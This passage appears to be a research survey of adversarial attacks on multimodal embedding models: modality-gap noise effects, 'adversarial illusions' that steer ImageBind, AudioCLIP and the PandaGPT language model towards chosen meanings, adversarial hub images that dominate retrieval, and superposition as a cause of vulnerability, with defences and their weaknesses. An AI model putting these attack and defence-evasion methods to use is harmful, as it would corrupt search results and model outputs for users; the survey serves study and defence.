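Now add noise (a, b) to the left-hand caption and the opposite noise (−a, −b) to the other, where a and b are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation 0.3. The captions remain opposite each other through the origin, so the left-hand one is still nearer if its dot product with y is positive:

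0.5 − 0.5a + gb > 0

The gap, g, multiplies only b, the noise along the gap direction. The total noise, −0.5a + gb, has standard deviation 0.3‖y‖, where ‖y‖ = √(0.25 + g²). The probability that the nearest caption changes is therefore Φ(−0.5 / (0.3‖y‖)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Gap g | Length ‖y‖ | Chance that noise changes the nearest caption | Smallest caption change that does so | Distance from the image to the boundary |
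|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.04% | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.12 | 7% | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 29% | 0.16 | 0.5 |

The boundary between the captions passes through the origin, and noise in the captions tilts it. The same tilt moves the boundary further at a distance of 3 than at a distance of 0, so the image is more likely to end up on the other side.

Theorem 3.4 generalises this. If the gap is perpendicular to the differences between captions, moving the image embedding across it leaves the margin (0.5 in the example) unchanged but brings the image closer to the captions. The effect of the noise is proportional to the distance between the image and the captions, so the move increases robustness. The theorem assumes noise that is equally strong in all directions and averages to zero over the captions, which is why the example uses opposite noise.

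The effect is smaller for CLIP than for the widest gap in the table. For embeddings of length 1, closing a perpendicular gap of 0.82 reduces the typical distance between an image and the centre of the captions by at least a fifth, and by more if the images form a tight cluster.

Shifting every caption embedding by the same vector v, perpendicular to all the differences between caption embeddings, does not change noise-free accuracy. The shift changes the squared distance from an image embedding to each caption embedding by the same amount, so the nearest caption remains nearest (Theorem 3.5). The shifted caption embeddings also all have the same length, so ranking by cosine similarity gives the same result.

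### An attack on the image

The table's last two columns describe what an attacker would need to do. One who can modify the captions needs to move each by only 1/(2‖y‖), in opposite directions. This distance shrinks as the gap grows, so a wide gap makes deliberate changes to the captions easier, as well as making random noise more harmful.

For an attacker who modifies the image, the relevant boundary is the one between the original captions, which is the vertical axis. The image embedding has to move 0.5 to the right to reach it, whether g is 0 or 3. Moving the embedding up or down, across the gap, doesn't change the classification. A targeted attack on such a classifier therefore doesn't need to bring the image embedding into the text region.

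Theorem 3.5 makes this exact, and it holds for any query, including an adversarial image. If a perturbed photograph of a dog is nearest to "ambulance" before the captions shift, it is still nearest to "ambulance" afterwards. The shift therefore leaves the classifier's accuracy unchanged, and every successful image attack on it continues to succeed with the same perturbation budget.

When someone searches for images with text, the stored images are instead the set X, and an attacker who uploads a perturbed image changes X and not the query. In the example, an attacker who controls only the item at (1, 0) must move it by 1.00 when g = 0, 0.68 when g = 1 and 0.31 when g = 3 to make it the nearest neighbour of y. A narrower gap could therefore make this attack harder, if the image encoder lets the attacker move embeddings along the gap direction. Chowers and colleagues tested noise and rephrasing,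 not optimised images, so it is still unknown whether the advantage holds in a real encoder.

### Closing the gap after training

The method that Chowers and colleagues propose requires no retraining. They compute the gap vector, remove the part of it that lies along the principal components of the captions, and move all captions towards the images by what remains. With V as the matrix of those components, the shift is

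Δ′ = Δ − VVᵀΔ

Removing this part makes the shift exactly perpendicular to the captions, as Theorem 3.5 requires, but can leave little or no shift. The embeddings of ImageNet's 1,000 class names will generally span all of a 512-dimensional space, in which case Δ′ is zero. A second version of the method therefore ignores the components along which captions vary least. It closes more of the gap but can change some decisions. In Chowers and colleagues' example, it improved robustness by about 10% and reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

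They first added independent Gaussian noise to the text embeddings in image classification and multiple-choice questions about images. For every model they tested, robustness rose as the gap narrowed and fell as it widened, while accuracy without noise stayed the same. Other kinds of independent, zero-mean noise gave similar results. These experiments closely follow the theorem's assumptions, so they mainly confirm that the gap in real encoders is close enough to perpendicular.

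A more practical test is quantisation, in which a search system saves memory by storing each coordinate at one of only a few possible levels. Chowers and colleagues divided the range from −3 to 3 into equal intervals, rounded both the text and the image embeddings, and again found that closing the gap beforehand made results more consistent. Their rounding is coarser than a well-chosen scheme would be, because the coordinates of a length-1 vector in 512 dimensions are typically only about 0.04 in size. Rounding errors also don't average to zero, and the best results came from minimising the gap measured after rounding.

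The results for rephrasing differ most from what the theory predicts. Changing "a photo of a dog" to "an image of a dog" moves the embeddings of all class names in a similar way, with almost no movement along the gap. According to the formula in the example, narrowing the gap should therefore help very little with such a change. But when Chowers and colleagues replaced the correct answers in the multiple-choice test with other accepted answers, and the wrong ones with random answers, accuracy rose as the gap closed. This is encouraging for everyday use, but the theorem doesn't explain it. One possible reason is that new answers change the embeddings in more varied ways than a new template does, and perhaps move them more along the gap.

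### Why studies disagree about closing the gap

Earlier experiments had given mixed results. Liang and colleagues improved CLIP's accuracy on satellite images from 54.1% to 56.5% by narrowing the gap, and on the everyday photographs of CIFAR-10 from 90.1% to 90.8% by widening it. Widening it from 0.82 to 0.97 also reduced how often CLIP assigned offensive labels to photographs of people, for every racial group tested.

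Sharma and Saxena attribute such disagreements to differences in how researchers change the gap and how applications use the embeddings. In 23 combinations of encoder and dataset, a single direction accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the image and text means. They compared four ways of removing the gap, three of which act only on this direction. Classification accuracy is in percentage points. The retrieval score measures how often a correct item appears near the top when all candidates belong to the other modality. The mixed index is the kind described at the start of this section. Both retrieval scores run from 0 to 1.

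| Change to the embeddings | Classification | Image–text retrieval | Mixed index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the modality's average coordinate along the direction | −2.06 | −0.069 | +0.132 |
| Delete the coordinate | −2.13 | −0.071 | +0.135 |
| Delete the coordinate, then rescale to length 1 | −9.14 | −0.143 | +0.122 |
| Subtract the modality's whole mean, then rescale | +2.47 | −0.014 | +0.169 |

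The losses in classification do not contradict Theorem 3.5, because the gap is not exactly perpendicular to the differences between class names. Sharma and Saxena subtract a fixed vector from the image embedding, which changes its similarity to each class name by an amount proportional to that name's coordinate along the gap direction. This amount would be the same for every name if the gap were exactly perpendicular to those differences. In practice it varied enough to change 27% of the predictions, but many of the changes cancelled out, so accuracy fell only from 60.7% to 58.7%. Chowers and colleagues avoid this problem by making the shift perpendicular before applying it.

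Much of the loss in retrieval performance came from rescaling the vectors after deleting a coordinate. The deletion shortens some vectors more than others, so rescaling them to length 1 inflates their similarities unequally. Sharma and Saxena used the geometry to derive a correction that restored 95% of the lost performance.

In an index that mixes images and text, the gap makes items rank by modality before meaning has any effect, so every method of removing it helped. The gap also hinders attacks, because a perturbed image has little chance of ranking above ordinary text for a text query, whatever the image contains. Removing the gap makes both relevant and malicious images more likely to appear in the results.

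All these methods change only the final embeddings, which LLaVA doesn't use, so they can't protect it. Only retraining changes the encoder, and the results of retraining also conflict. Fahim and colleagues spread the embeddings more evenly by adding terms to the loss. This narrowed the gap, improved classification and left retrieval about the same. When Mager and colleagues applied these terms to a different version of CLIP, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 51.9% to 43.6%. Raising the temperature to 0.70 closed the gap almost completely but reduced accuracy to 15.5%.

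Mager and colleagues got the best result with a different change to the loss. They included a few comparisons of images with other images and captions with other captions, so that moving the modalities apart no longer reduced the loss. With a mixing ratio of 1%, the gap shrank from 0.88 to 0.12 and ImageNet accuracy rose to 54.0%. Theorem 3.5 doesn't apply to a retrained encoder, because the image embeddings and the boundaries between captions both change. Retraining could make an attack on the image harder or easier, and accuracy and retrieval scores don't measure this.

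## Moving an image or sound next to a chosen meaning, or next to thousands of queries

Despite the modality gap, an attacker can move the embedding of an image or sound very close to that of a piece of text. In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023), Zhang, Jha and colleagues slightly altered a recording of a barking dog until its embedding was close to that of a text about a classical concert. The recording still sounded much like the original, but systems that used its embedding treated it as a concert. Zhang and colleagues call such an input an adversarial illusion.

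A related attack moves one image close to thousands of search queries at once, so that the image comes up first for most of them. The attack aims at the average of many embeddings, rather than at the embedding of a single input as an illusion does.

### Why one target vector misleads many tasks

Most of the experiments on illusions use two public encoders that extend CLIP to further modalities. ImageBind covers six, including images, text, sound and thermal images, and AudioCLIP covers images, text and sound. A system built on either one works in two stages:

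e = θ(x), then y = φ(e)

The encoder θ turns the input x into an embedding e, and the task φ produces a label, a search result, a picture or a text from e alone. If an attacker could make the embedding of an altered image equal that of a target text, every task would give the same output for both. The attacker would not need to know which tasks exist, and the attack would also work on tasks built later.

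In practice the match is only approximate. Let t be the target embedding and s the cosine similarity that the attacker achieves. For embeddings of length 1,

e = s·t + √(1 − s²)·r

where r is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to t. The similarity of e to any label w is therefore

e · w = s (t · w) + √(1 − s²) (r · w)

The first term is the target's similarities to the labels, multiplied by s, and the second is an error with a weight of 0.28 when s is 0.96 and 0.82 when s is 0.57. A classifier still picks the target label unless the error raises another label's similarity above the target label's. It can tolerate a large error, because a clean image's similarity to its own label averages only 0.29 in ImageBind. A generator uses every coordinate of e, so it probably needs a closer match.

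Zhang and colleagues paired each input with a random target label and measured how often a classifier chose that label. "Natural similarity" in the table is the average similarity between clean inputs and their correct labels.

| Input and encoder | Natural similarity | Budget | Similarity to target | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, ImageBind | 0.29 | 1/255 | 0.57 | 93% |
| Images, ImageBind | 0.29 | 16/255 | 0.96 | 100% |
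| Images, AudioCLIP | 0.14 | 1/255 | 0.36 | 90% |
| Images, AudioCLIP | 0.14 | 16/255 | 0.78 | 100% |
| Sounds, ImageBind | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 67% |
| Sounds, ImageBind | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.78 | 100% |
| Thermal images, ImageBind | 0.08 | 4/255 | 0.17 | 87% |
| Thermal images, ImageBind | 0.08 | 16/255 | 0.42 | 100% |

For images, a change of one colour level per pixel value was enough to bring the image about twice as close to the wrong label as images normally are to the right one. The thermal images had only two possible labels, "person" and "street", and 32% of these images received the wrong one before any alteration, so the thermal results are less impressive than they look. For sounds, at a budget of 0.005, the attack succeeded 93% of the time against AudioCLIP and 13% of the time against ImageBind. These rates are hard to compare because AudioCLIP takes a waveform and ImageBind takes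 a spectrogram, so the same budget permits different changes.

The same illusions also affected image generation. When BindDiffusion generated pictures from the ImageBind embeddings of the altered images, an independent classifier assigned 64% of the pictures to the target label. It assigned the correct label to only 42% of the pictures generated from the embeddings of clean images. The classifier still gave 77% of the altered images themselves their original label, so the perturbation was specific to the encoder.

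PandaGPT is a multimodal LLM that takes an ImageBind embedding as its input. Zhang and colleagues altered thermal images to move their embeddings towards that of a text about an armed criminal. GPT-4o classified 68% of PandaGPT's descriptions of the altered images as unsafe (the paper's text gives 64%), compared with none for the originals. Any mention of danger counted as unsafe, so this result doesn't show that PandaGPT repeated the target text. LLaVA doesn't use this single embedding, so the results don't directly carry over to it.

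A further experiment confirms that generators need a closer match than classifiers. Zhang and colleagues had no access to ImageBind's parameters, so they searched for illusions by querying it repeatedly. When they stopped each search as soon as the illusion fooled the classifier, similarity to the target averaged 0.26. The attack succeeded on classification 98% of the time, but none of the generated pictures matched the target. When they continued until similarity averaged 0.37, 38% of the pictures matched. One target vector can therefore mislead every task, but some tasks require a much closer match than others.

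Amazon's Titan, a commercial encoder with undisclosed parameters, was harder to attack. An attack using only repeated queries misled its classifications in 30% of cases. Starting the search from illusions computed on public encoders raised this to 42%, although only 3% of those illusions worked before the search. The test used 50 images, so the improvement was six images. The queries cost a little over a dollar per image.

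### Reconstructing the input and taking a vote

Illusions are more fragile than ordinary images. Zhang and colleagues compared images with blurred, flipped, compressed and otherwise altered copies of themselves. In ImageBind, ordinary images had an average similarity of 0.88 to their copies, while illusions had 0.37. JPEG compression alone cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 5% on ImageBind and to 27% on AudioCLIP. When Zhang and colleagues accounted for compression while computing the illusions, however, the success rates after compression were 88% and 94%, respectively.

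*Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar et al., 2025) proposes a defence that rebuilds the image before encoding it. Its best version uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code, adds random noise to the code and generates a new image from it. The network has learned to produce natural-looking images, so it tends to keep the visible content and lose the fine perturbation. The defence makes ten reconstructions with different noise, runs the encoder and the task on each, and returns the most common answer.

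They tested this on the ImageBind illusions, with BindDiffusion as the task. The table shows how often the generated picture received each label.

| Treatment of the input | Target label, illusions | Original label, illusions | Original label, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 42% |
| JPEG compression | 0% | 25% | 37% |
| Small random shift, rotation or rescaling | 0% | 32% | 36% |
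| One reconstruction | 0% | 22% | 43% |
| Vote over ten reconstructions | 0% | 43% | 46% |

All four treatments stopped the attacker from getting the target label. The vote's advantage is that it also restores the correct label about as often as if there had been no attack. Akbarian and colleagues did not combine voting with compression or random shifts, so we can't tell from the table how much of this advantage comes from the autoencoder. Part of the advantage probably comes from averaging out BindDiffusion's own mistakes, since the vote also improved results for clean images.

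The embeddings moved back too. The similarity between an illusion's embedding and that of the clean image was 0.11 without treatment and 0.82 after reconstruction. (The paper's introduction describes this as similarity to the correct text label, but clean images score exactly 1 on it, which an image and its label never do.)

An attacker who knows about the defence can include the autoencoder when computing the illusion. Akbarian and colleagues tried this for up to 3,000 steps per image. No attack reached their similarity threshold of 0.8, and most stayed below 0.19, whereas attacks without the autoencoder usually passed 0.8 within 1,000 steps. The threshold is strict, because attacks succeeded without the defence at an average similarity of 0.52, but 0.19 is well below that too.

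This result is encouraging, but it covers only one kind of attack on one encoder. Akbarian and colleagues attribute the attack's failure partly to the autoencoder disrupting the gradients, and an attacker may find another way to estimate them. JPEG compression also looked effective until Zhang and colleagues replaced it in their computation with a smooth approximation. The defence has not been tested on sounds or on AudioCLIP. It also probably adds more than the reported 2% to the running time, because that figure seems to count the autoencoder but not the nine additional runs of the encoder and the task.

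### Natural hubs

A search system compares a query with a gallery, the collection of items it can return. For a gallery item x, let N_k(x) be the number of queries that have x among their k nearest neighbours. *NeighborRetr* (2025) defines a hub as an item whose N_k is much higher than that of other items. Hubs arise without any attacker. In *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (2021), Bogolin, Croitoru and colleagues examined four text-to-video search systems and found that each returned a few videos extremely often and others never. *Balance Act* (2023) reports that hubs are also common when people search for images or sounds with text.

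Researchers disagree about the cause. Bogolin and colleagues describe one explanation, in which points in a high-dimensional space all lie at nearly the same distance from their mean. The few that lie slightly nearer to the mean are also slightly closer than average to the other points, which is enough to put them in many lists of neighbours.

### Why the average query is a good target

An attacker can exploit this by moving an item to the centre of the queries. Let q₁, …, q_N be query embeddings of length 1 and let c be their mean. The average cosine similarity between the queries and any vector v of length 1 is

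(1/N) Σᵢ qᵢ · v = c · v = ‖c‖ cos(v, c)

This is largest when v points in the direction of c, and the largest value is ‖c‖. No other position has a higher average similarity to the queries. The length of c follows from how similar the queries are to one another:

‖c‖² = c · c = (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ · qⱼ

The right-hand side is the average cosine over all pairs of queries, including each query paired with itself, which hardly matters when N is large. If this average is 0.36, a vector at the centre has an average similarity of √0.36 = 0.6 to the queries, although two random queries have an average similarity of only 0.36. The cone effect gives every encoder's embeddings a high average similarity, so it also makes the centre of the queries a good target for an attacker.

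Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, used this centre as the target for an altered image. Their measurements on ImageBind roughly agree with the formula. The average similarity between captions was 0.219, which predicts an average similarity of √0.219 = 0.468 between the captions and the centre, and they measured 0.454. The average similarity between a caption and its own image was only 0.311, so an image at the centre would, on average, be closer to a caption than the caption's own image is.

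The altered images did not quite reach the centre. Their average similarity to the captions was 0.392, which by the first formula corresponds to a cosine of 0.392/0.454 = 0.86 with the centre. An ordinary image had an average similarity of 0.014 to random captions, or a cosine of about 0.03 with the centre.

The attacker also doesn't need to know all the queries. If they average n random queries with average pairwise cosine ρ, the resulting direction achieves approximately this fraction of the best possible similarity to unseen queries:

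1 / √(1 + (1 − ρ)/(nρ))

For ρ = 0.219 the fraction is 47% with one query, 86% with ten and 98% with a hundred. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of further queries levelled off at around a hundred. They also found that hubs aimed at the single most central query came first for 11.8% of queries, compared with 85.1% for hubs aimed at the mean.

### One image for 21,000 captions

The main experiment used 5,000 MS COCO photographs as the gallery and 25,000 captions as queries. Zhang and colleagues built each hub from 100 random captions, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. On average, each hub ranked first for 21,136 of the 25,000 captions. The most common natural hub ranked first for 102, and the average image ranked first for five. With half the perturbation budget, the success rate was still 63%.

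The attack also worked on the other encoders. Hubs ranked first for 62% of captions in AudioCLIP and for 84% and 98% in two versions of OpenCLIP, a public reimplementation of CLIP. In text searches for sounds, an altered sound ranked first for 52% of queries in ImageBind and 58% in AudioCLIP.

A hub takes only one place in the results. In ImageBind, the share of captions whose true image came first fell from 48.4% to 10.9%, but the share whose true image was among the first ten fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%. Users who see ten results would mostly still find the image they wanted, but they would also see the hub. The effect is worse in a system that passes only the top result to a language model.

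An attacker may prefer a hub that appears only for one topic. Zhang and colleagues built such concept-specific hubs from captions that contained a particular word, or from one of 1,000 clusters of similar captions. Hubs for a word ranked first for 28.6% of the captions with that word, and were among the first ten for at most 0.7% of all captions. Hubs for a cluster ranked first for every caption in the cluster. This difference is expected from the formula for ‖c‖, because captions in a cluster are more similar to one another than captions that share a word.

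The cluster hubs were more conspicuous because they also ranked first for 8.6% of all captions (about 2,150), 21 times as many as the most common natural hub. Their perfect score may be somewhat inflated, since Zhang and colleagues seem to have tested them on the same captions they had used to build them. But hubs still worked when the attacker built them from other caption collections. Cluster hubs built from video descriptions ranked first for 91% of the matching MS COCO captions. Universal hubs, which target all queries, reached 36% under the same conditions.

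When the attacker had no access to the target encoder, the results depended on which other encoders the attacker had. Hubs computed on three of the four encoders ranked first for about 77% of captions when the fourth was ImageBind or the OpenCLIP version it builds on, but for 0.2% or less when the fourth was either of the other two. Searching by repeated queries worked a little on all four encoders, producing hubs that ranked first for 0.7% to 5% of captions and in the top ten for 15% to 23%.

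Zhang and colleagues also attacked an image-to-image search application from Pinecone, a company that sells vector databases. The application uses its own variant of CLIP, and they computed the hubs on a public variant. The hubs ranked first for 7.5% of queries and in the top five for 31.7%. The gallery contained only 200 photographs of birds, so a random image would be in the top five for 2.5% of queries. The result shows that hubs can work on a real application, but it is weak evidence about galleries with millions of items.

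### Why corrections for natural hubs miss narrow ones

Bogolin and colleagues proposed querybank normalisation to reduce natural hubness. The system keeps a bank of typical queries b₁, …, b_M and measures how similar each gallery item g is to all of them. It then replaces the similarity s(q, g) between a new query and the item with

η(q, g) = exp(β s(q, g)) / Σᵢ exp(β s(bᵢ, g))

where β, usually 20, controls the strength of the correction. An item that is close to many bank queries has a large denominator and so a low score. On MS COCO, this reduced the skewness of N_k, a measure of how unequally queries retrieve the items, from 0.56 to 0.16. The share of captions for which a CLIP model ranked the true image first rose from 30.3% to 34.8%.

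The correction penalises an item mainly for how many bank queries it is close to. Suppose an item has similarity s to m of the bank queries and the rest contribute little to the sum. The denominator is then about m·exp(βs), so the score for a new query with the same similarity s is about 1/m, whatever s is. The table applies the full formula to an illustrative bank of 1,000 queries and assumes a similarity of 0.014 between an item and the queries it doesn't match.

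| Gallery item | Similarity to the new query | Bank queries it matches | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True image | 0.31 | 5 | 0.13 |
| Universal hub | 0.39 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Concept-specific hub | 0.50 | 5 | 0.20 |

The universal hub drops far below the true image, but the concept-specific hub stays above it because it matches no more of the queries in the bank than an ordinary photograph does.

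Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in ImageBind. The correction reduced the share of captions for which universal hubs ranked first from 85.1% to 0.0%. Hubs for a word still ranked first for 22.9% of their target captions, down from 28.6%, and hubs for a cluster for 95.3%, down from 100%. The correction even made the cluster hubs less conspicuous, because it removed almost all their first-place rankings for unrelated captions.

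A concept-specific hub can also escape the correction entirely. Bogolin and colleagues correct a new query's similarities only if its best match also ranks first for some query in the bank. If the bank contains no queries about the attacker's topic, the hub may never rank first for any of them, and the system then uses its uncorrected similarity. Without this condition, though, accuracy can fall. When the bank came from a different kind of video, correcting every query reduced the share of correct first results from 14.9% to 11.6%, while the conditional version left it at 14.9%.

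Covering every topic would require a very large bank, and the system would have to repeat the measurements whenever someone adds an item. If it repeats them only occasionally, a new hub works until the next update. Zhang and colleagues also tested a variant that needs less computation, but universal hubs still appeared among the first ten results for 45% of captions, compared with 12% for the full correction. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) describes even natural hubness as largely unaddressed.

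Detection faces the same difficulty. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that ranks gallery items as more suspicious the more often they appear in results and the more varied the queries that return them. In galleries of about 5,000 items, nine of ten planted universal hubs were among the ten most suspicious items. When the planted hubs targeted single topics and the gallery also contained 15 harmless universal hubs, the harmless ones filled all the top places and the scanner found none of the planted ones. It found all of them when it used only queries on the attacked topic, but a defender would have to check every topic or guess the right one. Habler and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the scanner.

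### Does the modality gap help a hub?

Zhang and colleagues write that hubs exploit the modality gap. As evidence, they report that in image searches, hubs ranked first for 62% to 98% of text queries but only 4% to 20% of image queries. They suggest that matching items of the same modality are so similar that a hub has trouble outranking them. However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gap, because the image-to-image searches used a different collection, with 200 birds instead of 5,000 varied photographs, and the researchers never varied the gap itself.

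None of the studies tests what closing the gap would do, but their published averages allow a rough estimate. Suppose the system adds the gap vector Δ to every caption embedding, so that the mean caption embedding equals the mean image embedding. This adds x · Δ to the score of each image x. For ordinary images, x · Δ averages 0.278, which is the average similarity between images (0.292) minus the average similarity between images and random captions (0.014). The average score of a true image therefore rises from 0.311 to 0.589.

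A hub's highest possible average similarity to the queries is the length of the mean query. The queries are now images, so the maximum is the length of the mean image, √0.292 = 0.540.

| | Original captions | Captions moved onto the images |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the true image | 0.311 | 0.589 |
| Highest average score any single image can reach | 0.454 | 0.540 |

With the gap, a well-placed hub scores much higher than the average true image, but without it even a perfectly placed hub scores lower. Ordinary images have almost no component in the direction that all captions share, so an attacker who adds this component raises the hub's similarity to every caption, while the true images' scores stay the same. The gap therefore probably helps universal hubs. But which image ranks first also depends on the spread of the scores, and concept-specific hubs might keep their lead because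 their target queries are more alike.

Adding a fixed vector to every image embedding, but not to the captions, changes every image's score for a given caption by the same amount. The hub therefore keeps its rank unless the system also rescales the embeddings to length 1.

Closing the gap can also create hubs. In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) moved CLIP's image and class-name embeddings towards each other and counted how often the classifier chose each class. On ten datasets, a small shift often improved accuracy, but closing the gap completely made the classifier favour a few classes. These were largely the classes whose name embeddings lay furthest from the images along the gap direction, because the shift raised their scores most. In a search for images with text, the term x · Δ would favour some images over others in the same way, so a system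 that closed the gap to keep out an attacker's hub might promote natural hubs.

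## Features that share directions and interfere with one another

An illusion or a hub moves the whole embedding of an image towards a chosen point. But one vector also records many separate properties of the image, such as that it shows a dog or that the light is dim. Researchers who study the inside of networks call these properties features. They often assume that each feature has its own direction, so that the hidden representation h is approximately a weighted sum:

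h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i in the input, and wᵢ is a vector of length 1 in that feature's direction.

A space with d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. A network that stores more than d features in that space has to let some of their directions overlap, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks do this when it reduces their error, and suggested that the overlaps make networks easier to attack.

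### Why networks tolerate the overlap

A later layer can read the strength of feature j by taking the dot product of h with wⱼ:

wⱼ · h = fⱼ + Σ fᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ), summed over all other features i

The sum is interference, the effect of other features on the readout of feature j. It is zero if the directions are perpendicular. Otherwise, the average squared overlap between n directions in d dimensions is at least (n − d) / (d(n − 1)). *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews this classical bound.

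The individual overlaps can still be tiny. The language model Llama 3 8B has more than 128,000 possible output tokens, but its vectors have only 4,096 coordinates. If each token has its own direction, the bound requires a typical overlap of only about 0.015.

Interference also stays small if the features are sparse, meaning each is zero for most inputs. A non-linear function can then remove most of the remaining interference. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 90% of inputs, it stored all five, arranged as a regular pentagon.

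The network learns to handle the combinations of features in its training data. An attacker can create other combinations, in which many small overlaps between feature directions add up.

### Five features in a plane

The five directions of the pentagon are 72 degrees apart around the circle. Each feature has an overlap of cos 72° = 0.309 with its two neighbours and cos 144° = −0.809 with the other two.

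If every feature starts at zero and features 2 and 5, the neighbours of feature 1, each rise by *a*, the readout of feature 1 rises by 2 × 0.309*a* = 0.618*a*, although feature 1 is still zero. The readouts of features 2 and 5 rise by only 0.191*a* each, because their directions overlap negatively. The hidden vector is the same as that of an input containing only feature 1 at strength 0.618*a*, so every later layer processes the two inputs identically. If the five directions were perpendicular, the readout of feature 1 would not change.

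An attacker who can change all five features can shift the readout of feature 1 further, since the changes add to it with weights 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309. A change of a given Euclidean length can shift the readout by at most √(1 + 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809²) = 1.58 times that length. If the directions were perpendicular, the factor would be 1. For n features spread evenly over d dimensions, the factor is √(n/d), the square root of the number of features per dimension.

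### Experiments that vary superposition

Elhage and colleagues used sparsity to control how many features their toy networks stored per dimension. They calculated the most damaging change to the input, limited to 10% of the average input's length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. But they hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, because other theories explain such examples without it.

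Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the experiment with a more conventional gradient attack on toy networks that compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions. More superposition again made the networks more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. The arrangement of the directions therefore matters as well as their number.

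They also intervened in the other direction by training new networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. This made the networks more robust and reduced the number of features per dimension. In the pair they compared in detail, different features overlapped about twice as much on average in the non-robust network as in the robust one.

The only real networks Gorton and Lewis tested were versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, trained on ImageNet with different levels of robustness. Nobody knows the true features of such a network, so they used sparse autoencoders, which approximate each hidden vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. The autoencoders reconstructed the hidden vectors of the more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. This evidence is indirect, because hidden vectors that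 vary along fewer dimensions might also be easier to reconstruct.

Gorton and Lewis also found that a strong attack raised the average number of active autoencoder features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as we would expect if attacks work by activating many interfering features. A weaker, one-step attack raised it only to 128. They had no way to change superposition in ResNet18 directly, so they couldn't test whether reducing it would make the network robust.

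Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that robust training doesn't always reduce superposition. They also used sparse autoencoders, but estimated the number of features from how evenly activity was spread among them. Robust training increased this number in two-class classifiers, at most doubling it, but reduced it by up to 60% in classifiers with ten classes. Wider networks were more likely to gain features.

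These results contradict the simple prediction that a network must give up features to become robust. They may be consistent with the ResNet18 result, because Bereska and colleagues found reductions on complex tasks, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes. A count of features also doesn't show which of them overlap. A network could store more features and still keep those that affect its decision nearly perpendicular to the others.

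### Predicting the attack from the overlaps

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted the form of an attack as well as its success. Their toy classifier receives several pieces of evidence for each class, compresses them into a few dimensions, and must output the class with the most evidence. The correct class can be recalculated after any change to the input, so they can count an attack as successful only if it changes the classifier's answer without changing the correct one.

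Let E be the matrix that compresses the input and w_s and w_t the directions from which the network reads the source and target classes. The change δ that most increases the target's score relative to the source's, for a given Euclidean length, is proportional to

Eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

In these networks, the columns of E point in nearly the same directions as the class readouts. Each input value therefore changes in proportion to the overlap between its own class's readout and w_t − w_s, even if that class is neither the source nor the target.

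In the pentagon, suppose feature 1 has strength 1, the others are at zero, and the attacker wants feature 2 to have the highest readout. If negative values are allowed, the smallest change that makes the two readouts equal is −0.14, +0.14, +0.22, 0 and −0.22 for features 1 to 5. This leaves feature 1 at 0.86 and feature 2 at only 0.14. The largest changes are to features 3 and 5, which are neither the source nor the target.

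The same calculation gives the cost of each target:

| Target, starting from feature 1 | Overlap with feature 1 | Smallest change needed |
|---|---|---|
| A neighbour (feature 2 or 5) | 0.309 | 0.37 |
| A distant feature (3 or 4) | −0.809 | 0.63 |
| Any feature, if all five are perpendicular | 0 | 0.71 |

Superposition reduces the perturbation needed to reach every target in this example, but neighbouring features need a much smaller perturbation than distant ones. An attacker pushing towards feature 3 would first make feature 2's readout the highest, unless they shrink the hidden vector to zero. In the perpendicular case, the attacker also has to make the target feature itself as strong as the source, so the input no longer clearly belongs to its original class.

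Gradient attacks on Stevinson and colleagues' toy classifiers had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted change. This agreement is weaker evidence about superposition than it seems, because the classifiers are linear and the formula for the predicted change is the gradient of the difference between two scores. A gradient attack should therefore find that change with or without superposition.

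In the control experiments, when the bottleneck had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. The number of classes alone can't explain the drop, because accuracy was still 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions. When Stevinson and colleagues forced one class to stay perpendicular to the rest, attacks between other classes left that class's inputs unchanged.

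The training data influenced which classes overlapped. Features that often occurred together moved to positions where they interfered less. With uncorrelated data, networks trained from different random starting weights arrived at different arrangements, and only 5% of attacks computed on one network worked on another. With strongly correlated data, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% of the attacks worked on another network.

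### From toy models to image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, on four sets of photographs. Each network had a narrow layer before the class scores. For each successful attack, they compared how much the perturbation pushed towards each class with how much that class overlapped with w_t − w_s. They left out the source and target classes because including them would have inflated the agreement.

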